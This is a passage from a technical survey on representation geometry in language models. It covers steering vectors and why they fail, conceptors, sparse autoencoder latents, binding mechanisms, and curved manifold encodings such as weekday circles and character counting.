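| Neither | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 3 |

In the first row, each feature rises by 0.4 but the neuron stays at zero, so the vector has only side effects. On a text that already contains x₁, the same vector raises the neuron to 0.8. With α = 1 and an empty text, the sum works as hoped because it reproduces the features of a text that contains both. With α = 2, the output is three times its natural maximum.

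In the "Michael Jordan" example, the sum also strengthens whatever later layers derive from either name alone, such as other people called Michael. Adding v₁₂, the separate direction for the full name, avoids this, but only after a layer has written that direction.

A fixed vector can't express a condition. Suppose someone wants replies to be formal only when they are in French. Adding αs to the activation h raises a linear readout of formality, w·h, by the same amount, αw·s, for French and English. Any difference in the effect has to come from thresholds and other nonlinear steps in later layers, which the experimenter does not control.

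### When one steering vector is unreliable

Even a single steering vector often fails on individual inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, such as whether it would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun computed a difference-of-means steering vector from 250 questions at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, applied it to 500 others, and measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Steering helped on average, but it moved the gap the wrong way for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50% across the sets.

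Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each training pair. The other is separability along the line through the class means,

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √(½(s₁² + s₀²)),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each class after projection onto that line. Higher values of both went with larger effects and fewer reversals. This agrees with the signal-to-noise result of Bhattarai and Alhanai.

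Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the model barely represents the behaviour and the differences are mostly noise. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all performed about equally well, and steering still moved 29 to 43% of answers the wrong way.

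Braun also found directions that completely separated the two classes, even for behaviours where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that those behaviours are easy to read, because Braun fitted and displayed the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate so few points under almost any labelling.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that many geometrically distinct vectors produced equivalent behaviour, for five traits in two models. The vectors shifted behaviour as intended, but this does not show which direction, if any, stores the concept.

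Steering fails on individual prompts for more than one reason. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped failed prompts by their geometry. The largest group contained 30 to 90% of failures, depending on the family of test cases. In this group, the activation had a negative dot product with the steering vector before steering. Another 10 to 27% of failures occurred where small disturbances had large effects on later computation, and steering had almost no effect in the intended direction.

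The strength needed to steer with an SAE latent can be partly predicted from the dictionary alone. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest strength at which each latent raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary, with high average cosine similarity to their 50 nearest neighbours, tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best geometric measure had a correlation of −0.27. The relation disappeared at the deepest layer tested in the 2B model, and regressions explained almost none of the variation in the actual strengths.

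Khan and colleagues suggest that a crowded latent may be easy to steer because steering it pushes many related latents at once. If two latents have cosine similarity c, adding α of one also adds about αc along the other. The study did not measure effects on other behaviours, so a latent that ranks as "steerable" could isolate its concept badly.

### Adding several steering vectors

Geometry explains some of what goes wrong when vectors are added. If two vectors of length one have cosine similarity c, their sum has a component of 1 + c along each. *ORBIT* (2026) reports c = −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" in one model layer, so adding them leaves each trait with 0.55 of its intended push. For "casual" and "empathetic", c = 0.46, so each gets 1.46. Unequal lengths can make the distortion worse. If the "expert" vector were three times as long as the "concise" one, the component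 along "concise" would be 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, and the sum would push the model away from concise replies. *ORBIT* found that lengths vary substantially between traits, and that the trait with the longest vector changes with depth.

Correcting for length and overlap does not remove the problem. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They combined up to four at a time in emails and summaries, using four methods:

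- making the vectors perpendicular before adding them;
- adding each at a different layer;
- averaging them after tuning each strength;
- averaging them after scaling each to length one.

With two vectors, every method weakened the traits' expression by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated the other. Adding more vectors weakened it further, and stronger steering made the text less coherent. Some traits were hard to steer even alone. Steering for formal tone worked well in both models, but steering for rhyme did not, perhaps because rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, while the vector acts on every token.

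Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success with vectors for output language, conciseness and refusal. They tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, adding each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. The vectors were nearly perpendicular. The language and refusal vectors combined well, and on average worked better than written instructions in all four models. Combining language with conciseness was less reliable and generally worked less well than instructions.

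Kang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly. But that overlap appears in late layers, whereas in the 8B model they added the vectors at layers 6 and 14 of 32. The comparison with instructions is also uneven because models often refuse harmful prompts, which lowers the baseline for every combination that involves refusal. Near-perpendicular vectors probably help, as the formula 1 + c predicts, but three attributes are too few to show that being near-perpendicular is enough.

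### Conceptors: AND, OR and NOT for subspaces

A conceptor is a matrix that replaces the single direction with a whole set of directions, each with its own weight. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, computed conceptors from 100 pairs of sentences per concept, pooling both ends of the scale, such as positive and negative sentiment. The steps are:

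1. Collect the N activations as the rows of a matrix X and compute R = XᵀX/N.
2. Choose a number a, the aperture, and compute C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹.
3. During a run, replace h with βCh, or with the blend (1 − β)h + βCh, where β sets the strength.

If the training activations have mean square σ along one of R's principal directions, C multiplies that component of h by σ/(σ + a⁻²). The factor is close to 1 for directions the training sentences use heavily and close to 0 for those they hardly use. C is therefore a soft version of a projection. Conceptors also have logical operations in closed form:

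- NOT A = I − A
- A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- A OR B = NOT(NOT A AND NOT B)

When A and B share a principal direction, the formulas reduce to ordinary arithmetic on their factors p and q. For example, AND becomes pq/(p + q − pq).

| Factor in A | Factor in B | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

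Suppose concept A mainly uses one direction and concept B mainly uses a perpendicular one, as in the last two rows of the table. AND multiplies both by 0.10, so it shrinks the whole activation equally along the two directions. With sharper conceptors, whose factors are exactly 0 or 1, AND keeps only the intersection of the two subspaces. Two different lines through the origin meet only there, so the intersection of two one-dimensional concepts contains only the zero vector, even when the angle between them is small.

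An intersection also differs from co-occurrence. A text with both features has the activation v₁ + v₂, which lies on neither line, so a sharp AND removes it. OR keeps the whole plane, which contains v₁ + v₂ but also v₁ and v₂ alone. No subspace can contain only the activations of texts with both features, because any subspace that contains v₁ + v₂ also contains zero and −(v₁ + v₂), which represent no such text. The AND of two conceptors retains what the activations for two topics have in common, whereas the logical AND of two features marks a region on one side of a threshold.

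Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested AND on two pairs of concepts in Gemma-2-2B, with 300 multiple-choice questions per pair. Each question had one answer that reflected both concepts, one for each concept alone, and a neutral one. They measured overlap as the mean squared cosine between the ten main directions of each concept, which ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives the probability of the intended answer without and with steering.

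| Concepts | Overlap | "Both", with AND | One concept only, with AND NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political stance, sentiment | 0.19 | 0.26 → 0.32 | Sentiment: 0.27 → 0.33 |
| Abortion, LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.34 | Abortion: 0.20 → 0.27 |

They conclude that AND needs overlap to be meaningful. The geometry supports this, but the probabilities hardly do, since the probability of "both" rose slightly more for the pair with less overlap. In that pair, AND also raised the probability of the answer about politics alone, from 0.28 to 0.31, and the model did not choose "both" more often. The measure of overlap is hard to interpret because R is not centred and so includes the average activation. If that direction is common to all text, it adds about 0.1 to any overlap between ten-dimensional subspaces. AND NOT gave the clearest result. For the second pair, it also lowered the probability of the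 answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22.

For single concepts, conceptors did better than the two additive methods in the same study. On 500 new prompts, steering Gemma-2-2B with the sentiment conceptor raised the sentiment score in 68% of cases, against 56% for both additive methods. For political stance, the figures were 53% and 50%, close to chance. Text became repetitive or incoherent in 13% of the settings that blended Ch with h and in 38% of those that replaced h, compared with 30% and 58% for the additive methods. However, neither additive method used the usual difference between the two ends of the scale. The closer one subtracted the mean of random sentences from the pooled mean of both ends.

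Unlike addition, multiplication by a conceptor C cannot introduce something that is absent from h. If h has no component along one of C's principal directions, Ch has none either. And since C(−h) = −Ch, a conceptor for sentiment does not steer toward either positive or negative. In a test on political questions, a conceptor raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80, strengthening a tendency the model already had.

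### Interference and unstable sets of latents

Another way to combine concepts is to switch on the SAE latents for each one and let the decoder add their directions. Because of superposition, every added direction has small dot products with the directions of latents that should stay off. Suppose 16,384 latents have random directions in 2,500 dimensions, and each switches on when its input exceeds 0.5. Adding k unit-length directions then gives any other latent an unwanted input with a standard deviation of about √(k/2,500).

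| Directions added | Standard deviation | Expected number of false activations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.2 | about 100 |

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, argues that this growth in interference leads to an abrupt collapse beyond a critical number of combined features. According to Zhou, ReLU makes the interference one-sided, so errors that would average out in a linear system build up instead. In features from a vision-language model processing images of simple shapes, the collapse occurred with fewer combined features than the theory predicts for random directions, because related features overlap more. The growth of interference is well founded, but the exact threshold is not, because the argument linking one-sided errors to collapse is partly heuristic and the experiments are limited and do not measure the quality of steered text.

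Combining concepts can also remove latents in ordinary text, without any steering. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, placed up to five compatible adjectives before each of 200 nouns and recorded the active latents at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the noun's original latents. If latents worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would instead keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The losses grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth, and the pattern was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

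The method itself can succeed under ideal conditions. In synthetic data built from 70 known features, sufficiently wide SAEs activated nearly the union of the expected latents when two features occurred together. Bolik and colleagues examined several explanations for the losses in real models:

- **Timing.** In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation. The figure was lower in early and late layers.
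- **Suppression.** About 80% of these earlier-active latents had inputs near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative ones, so active suppression is uncommon.
- **Absorption.** A more specific latent might replace a general one, but SAEs designed to reduce this effect showed similar losses.
- **Interference.** Small overlaps between directions are unlikely to account for losses of this size.

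A latent that falls just below its threshold counts the same as one that disappears completely, so the count probably overstates how much the representation changes. The result still undermines reading the set of active latents as a list of what the text means. Bolik and colleagues also compared these sets with human judgements and found that the overlap between the set for "bird" and the set for a particular bird had almost no relation to how typical people consider that bird. The sets were no better than the original activations for sorting words into categories.

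### The binding problem

Some differences in meaning are lost in a sum even without interference. Binding is the record of which property belongs to which entity. If an activation simply adds up the features of a scene, "red square, blue circle" becomes

v_red + v_square + v_blue + v_circle,

and "blue square, red circle" gives the same four terms in a different order. The two vectors are identical, so no probe of any kind can distinguish them.

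Directions for conjunctions of these features would not distinguish the two scenes. "Red" and "square" are present in both scenes, so their AND is 1 in both. The network has to compute whether the same object is red and square.

A role–filler representation does this by multiplying before it adds. The fillers here are the colours, and the roles are the shapes that carry them. Let red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and likewise square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. Adding the tables for the two objects gives:

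| | Red, square | Red, circle | Blue, square | Blue, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue ⊗ square + red ⊗ circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let u be a vector whose dot product is 1 with the role "square" and 0 with "circle". Multiplying the table by u gives the filler for the square, which is its colour: (1, 0) for red in the first scene and (0, 1) for blue in the second. This step, called unbinding, is linear and works exactly for any number of roles, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe can therefore read "the square is red" from one entry of the table.

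Changing the colour is harder because the correct edit depends on the current filler. Adding (blue − red) ⊗ square turns the red square in the first scene blue and leaves the circle alone. In the second scene, where the square is already blue, adding the same vector gives a coefficient of −1 for a red square and 2 for a blue one. The table also has as many entries as the product of the two vector lengths, so it grows quickly unless the network compresses it.

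### How far role–filler products restore linearity

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks store structured information in this form, after a linear map W that compresses or rotates the table:

h ≈ W·vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where vec writes the table as one long vector. They fitted the formula to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-number sequences. When they replaced the networks' internal states with the approximations, the output was correct 99.97% of the time on average.

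Zhang and McCoy also applied the formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, using the activation at the final full stop. The formula explained over 60% of the variance in each of three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and over 90% in models trained to produce sentence embeddings. They derived linear probes for subject, verb and object from the fitted formula, and these largely matched probes trained in the usual way. They also used the formula to predict how an activation changes when the subject changes. Inserting the predicted activations affected the language models almost exactly as the real ones did, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions, so the fitted structure captures information that the models use.

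It is less clear how strongly this supports role–filler products. In the tests with inserted activations, the filler vectors had 128 dimensions, more than the 82 words in the dataset, so W can assign an unrelated vector to every word–role pair. A good fit therefore shows that the contributions of subject, verb and object combine by addition, but not that "actor" has a common code as subject and as object. Better evidence comes from an exploratory test in which the approximation generalised to word–role pairs that Zhang and McCoy had left out of training.

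The account still describes the activation as a linear sum, but the features are now pairs, such as "actor as subject". Forming a pair from its two parts still requires multiplication. In some of the recurrent networks, both trained and derived linear probes did poorly at certain sequence positions, although the network's own decoder could use the approximated state. Compression by W is one possible reason, since Garg and colleagues' results on superposition show that a sum can preserve information that no set of dot products can recover. The fixed sentence pattern also supplied the roles in advance, which ordinary text does not.

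### How language models bind entities

A transformer does not have to store a whole scene in one vector, because each token has its own position. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach a binding identifier to each entity and to its attribute. In the simplest version the identifier is a vector, b₁ for the first pair and b₂ for the second. "Red square, blue circle" then becomes four activations:

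red + b₁, square + b₁, blue + b₂, circle + b₂.

In "blue square, red circle", "red" carries b₂ instead. The model finds the colour of the square by matching the square's identifier to a colour's. This compares two activations with each other, which a probe with fixed weights does not do. Averaging over the four positions would lose the binding again, because the activations add up to the same total in both scenes.

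Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea by swapping the stored activations of two attributes. If the model relied on the attributes' positions in the text, it would then have paired each attribute with the wrong entity. It kept the original pairs, as expected if the identifiers move with the activations.

If identifiers are vectors, a linear edit should also be able to change the binding. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test of this. The test averages the activation at the queried entity over many prompts, separately for entities from the first pair and from the second. It then subtracts one mean from the activations of entities left out of the averages, adds the other mean, and checks whether the model names the other entity's attribute. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), related interventions did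 change which attribute the model retrieved. They acted on a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, which suggests that the identifiers largely record order.

Models use more than order to retrieve a bound item. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks and found three retrieval mechanisms. For the prompt "Ann has the pen, Bob has the cup, Eve has the map. What does Bob have?", the positional mechanism retrieves the item in the second group, the lexical mechanism retrieves the item in Bob's group, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to "cup" itself.

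The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms normally give the same answer, but they can give different answers when the activation carrying the retrieval signal is copied into another prompt. If the other prompt is "Bob has the key, Eve has the hat, Ann has the cup", the positional signal leads to "hat", the lexical one to "key" and the reflexive one to "cup". The reflexive mechanism fails if the new prompt contains no cup. With many groups in the context, the positional signal becomes diffuse for those in the middle, so an edit that changes only this signal may work in a two-item example and fail in a longer list.

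## Concepts arranged on circles, spirals and other curves

Most features discussed so far are present or absent, like the word "not", or present to some degree, like formality. Other concepts take one of many ordered values, such as the day of the week, a person's age or the number of characters in a line of text. Language models often represent these values as points along a curve. Researchers call such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, a manifold.

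### Planes, curves and onions

Encodings called "nonlinear" affect linear tools in very different ways. In the mildest case, a concept needs several directions. For example, a city's position has a latitude and a longitude, so it takes up a flat two-dimensional subspace, and a linear probe can read each coordinate separately.

A concept's values can also lie on a curve within a flat subspace. If the seven weekdays form a circle in a plane, for example, their two coordinates depend on each other, because each horizontal position on the circle allows at most two vertical positions.

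In the most extreme case, no fixed subspace holds the value. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found this in small recurrent networks (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). These networks process a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single state vector. The vector stores the first and second tokens along the same directions, and only the size of each token's contribution indicates its position. The researchers call this an onion representation because a decoder has to remove the largest contribution, like the outer layer of an onion, before it can read the next.

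A concept that spans several directions may be a combination of simpler ones. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts. The parts may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude are in their example, or never active together, like separate directions for breeds of dog. A circular feature is irreducible because it cannot be split in either way.

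Whether these encodings contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis depends on what counts as a direction.

| Encoding | "Every concept is one direction" | "Every concept has its own flat subspace" |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent coordinates | Contradicts it, unless each coordinate counts as a concept | Consistent |
| Curve in a flat subspace | Contradicts it | Consistent |
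| Onion code | Contradicts it | Contradicts it |

Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in the right-hand column's sense and nonlinear in the middle column's sense. All three encodings are compatible with the weak form.

### The week as seven points

Suppose Monday lies at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1, and each later day is another 360/7 ≈ 51.4° around it.

| Day | Coordinates (x, y) | Score along the best single direction |
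|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.00 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.78 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.97 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.43 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.43 |

A probe that uses only x gives the same score to Tuesday and Sunday, to Wednesday and Saturday, and to Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction gives the days in each pair different scores. The last column uses a tilt of 12.9°, which maximizes the smallest gap between scores. That gap is still only 0.19, whereas neighbouring days are 0.87 apart in the plane. The scores are also out of order, with Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

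If the seven days are evenly spaced on a unit circle, the two directions that span its plane are enough to identify each day. The dot product with Tuesday's point is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.81 picks out Tuesday. The other six days can each have a similar probe in the same plane. However, no single direction measures the day of the week in order.

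Steering is harder. Moving one day forward is a rotation,

(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y),

and no fixed vector has this effect on every day. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies well outside the circle and on the side of Thursday nearer to Wednesday. Removing a single direction also fails. Projecting out x leaves y, which still has a different value for each day, so erasing the weekday requires removing both directions.

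A straight path between distant days passes close to the centre. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre. There, the dot product is 0.20 with both Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.05 with both Monday and Thursday, so the activation doesn't match any day strongly. On a circle of twelve months, the path from January to July passes exactly through the centre, which is the average of all the months. A path along the circle stays at a constant distance from the centre and passes through the days or months in between.

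Engels and colleagues found such circles in 2024 by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days and months formed circles in calendar order. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day. Doing this in early layers changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. Despite having the circles, GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly.

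### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account of a model computing with a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model has to predict a line break when the next word would not fit on the line. Because it receives tokens rather than letters, it has to count characters from the lengths of the tokens.

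A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve resembling a helix rather than along a single direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages. A linear probe can succeed here because some weighted sum of the six coordinates rises steadily with the count.

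Two experiments tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second, Gurnee and colleagues took a line 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for the current count and added the average for another count. Making this change within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The subspace therefore does well on all three tests for isolating a concept, at least for this task.

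Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. The first is resolution. Along a single ray, 150 distinguishable values would need a very large range of magnitudes, and transformers rescale activations before each block, which removes much of the difference in length. The second is that the model has to compare the current count i with the line width k. If each were a single number, a dot product between them would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where the two match. On a circle where each character corresponds to an angle δ, the model can first rotate the count by ε characters. The dot product is then

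cos((i + ε − k)δ),

which is largest when the width exceeds the count by ε.

The weight matrices of some attention heads twist the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near. A single head's output is ambiguous. One head, for example, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish all the relevant values, and their summed output traces a new curve for the number of characters remaining.

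Near the end of the model, the geometry becomes simpler. The number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the next word, n, lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. If each were exactly a straight line, with unit directions u and w, the activation would contain ru + nw, and

(w − u)·h = n − r.

A positive score means that the word does not fit. On real text, a flat boundary fitted to the averages predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors occur because the model mispredicts the next word. The model thus uses curved encodings to compare two quantities, but a linear readout can use the result. A researcher who examined only the late layers would find a nearly linear concept.

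### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the counting curve through ten latents of a sparse dictionary. One latent was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, the next at 45 to 65, and so on. Usually two or three were active at once, and their weighted sum followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, contrast this pattern with an ideal they call capture. An SAE captures a curve if one small group of latents S can reconstruct every point x on it:

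|x − Σ fᵢdᵢ| ≤ ε, summing only over latents in S,

where S has no more members than the flat subspace around the curve has dimensions. The same latents then represent every value, and only their strengths change.

In tiling, each latent instead covers a limited range of values. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution. In shattering, different stretches of the curve activate almost entirely separate sets of latents. In dilution, the active sets overlap heavily, but no small group of latents covers the whole curve.

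The SAE's design favours tiling. Latent strengths cannot be negative, so without an offset an SAE needs at least three latents to cover a circle around the origin, and most points need two of them active. Seven latents, one per day of the week, can reconstruct the seven points with one active at a time. A training objective that penalises active latents favours the seven-latent solution if the dictionary has enough latents.

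Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on known manifolds by generating 48 of them in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They added several together to form each activation, then trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. The manifolds shattered when fewer were active and became diluted when many more were.

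They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. None represented the curves for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years with a compact group of latents. Adding latents kept improving reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupied. Some of the latents for years were active once every ten years, following the last digit, while others indicated the decade. The SAEs still reconstructed the activations well, so they had preserved the curves, but split each one across scattered latents.

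Tiling could explain why steering with a single latent is often unreliable. If a latent represents one stretch of a curve, turning it up pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Tiling could also explain why some latents disappeared when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun, since a small move along a curve can switch one latent off and its neighbour on.

Finding which latents belong together is difficult because neighbouring tiles need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at when latents are active. They set sᵢ to +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

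p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. Links are positive between latents that jointly capture a curve and strongly negative between latents that tile it, because activity in one tiling latent makes activity in another unlikely. The method groups latents with strong links of either sign.

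On nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures, the Ising links separated the groups clearly, but similarity between latent directions did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, also worked well. The Ising method, applied to a full SAE without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still describe the method as a workaround, because many latents respond to several concepts, which makes the groups less distinct.

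### Steering along the curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, an obvious alternative to adding a vector is to move the activation along that curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?":

1. Average the activations at layer 28 for all questions with the same answer, after reducing them to 64 dimensions.
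2. Fit a smooth curve through these averages, so that each position u on the curve gives an activation s(u).
3. To steer from one value to another, move u in small steps and replace the model's activation with s(u).

Straight steering moved along (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, with the same start and end points as the curve. The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight line probability jumped between non-adjacent days (the paper's term is "teleportation"). Near the middle of some paths, unrelated words became more likely than any of the concept's values.

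To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary answer probabilities. They computed the distance, −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), from each steered distribution p to the nearest distribution q on this curve, and averaged it over the path. Lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
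| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve was 2.8 times better. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the connection held in reverse. When they searched for activations that would make the outputs change smoothly from one value to the next, the resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. In another experiment, the model learned an arbitrary 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the position on that axis and had little effect on the other. This is good evidence on the second test, whether steering avoids side effects.

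The size of the gain needs careful interpretation because both methods start and finish at the same activations and differ only in between. Someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" instead of "Monday" can add the difference between the two days' average activations. The measure of naturalness also depends on a curve fitted through a few average outputs, so for weekdays it gives high scores to smooth blends of neighbouring days, even if the model rarely produces them.

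Curveball steering applies the same idea to behaviours with no obvious order. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, start from examples with and without a behaviour and use polynomial kernel PCA. This method finds the main directions of variation after implicitly adding products of the activation's entries, such as x₁x₂ and x₁², as new coordinates. A straight step in this expanded space becomes a curved one in the original space. At each generated token, the method

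1. maps the activation into the expanded space;
2. adds α times the difference between the class means;
3. maps the result back approximately, and restores the part of the activation that the mapping could not represent.

Because the mapping is curved, the size and direction of the change depend on the starting activation. In synthetic data, the method stayed closer to the true surface than straight steering when curvature was high, and the two methods performed similarly when curvature was low. Results in two small language models were mixed. The first four rows of the table show the increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The last four show the increase in the score, out of 100, that a judge model gave to free text.

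| Behaviour or trait | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 93.4% | 2.1% | 17% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | 14.9% | 2.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Self-awareness | 25.4% | 0.6% | 24% | 14% |
| Wealth-seeking | 6.7% | 2.3% | 28% | 15% |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Humour | 75 | 85 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
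| Rudeness | 100 | 61 | 26.1 | 85.7 |
| Sadness | 100 | 85 | 19.5 | 15.4 |

Curved steering outperformed straight steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions but only three of the eight on free text, with one tie. Straight steering barely changed Phi's choices, so part of curved steering's large gain on Phi may reflect a weak baseline. The results support trying curved steering when a straight vector fails, but not replacing straight vectors in general. Curved steering also requires more computation per token and more training examples.

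### Whether anything lies between two days

A smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week also passes through points between them, but those points may not represent meaningful values, such as late Monday night for a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues noted in 2024 that ordinary activations for days of the week cluster at seven points with nothing between them. However, the phrase "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle might represent continuous time.

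Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this and found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. They fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues but moved the activation of the weekday token at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They measured the effect at layer 28, at the end of the sentence. Equal steps along the curve had little effect near each weekday, but between weekdays they changed the later activations and outputs quickly.

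They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 alters layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest in seven regions, each centred on a weekday, that extend inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around activations that occur naturally, which suggests that the points between the spokes rarely occur in the model.

Adding a time of day to the prompt did not fill the gaps between weekdays. Across 22 clock times, 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, late hours moved the activation towards the next day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

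Stronger evidence came from intervening on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, a direction outside the circle's plane, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore has a usable direction for time of day that is separate from the circle.

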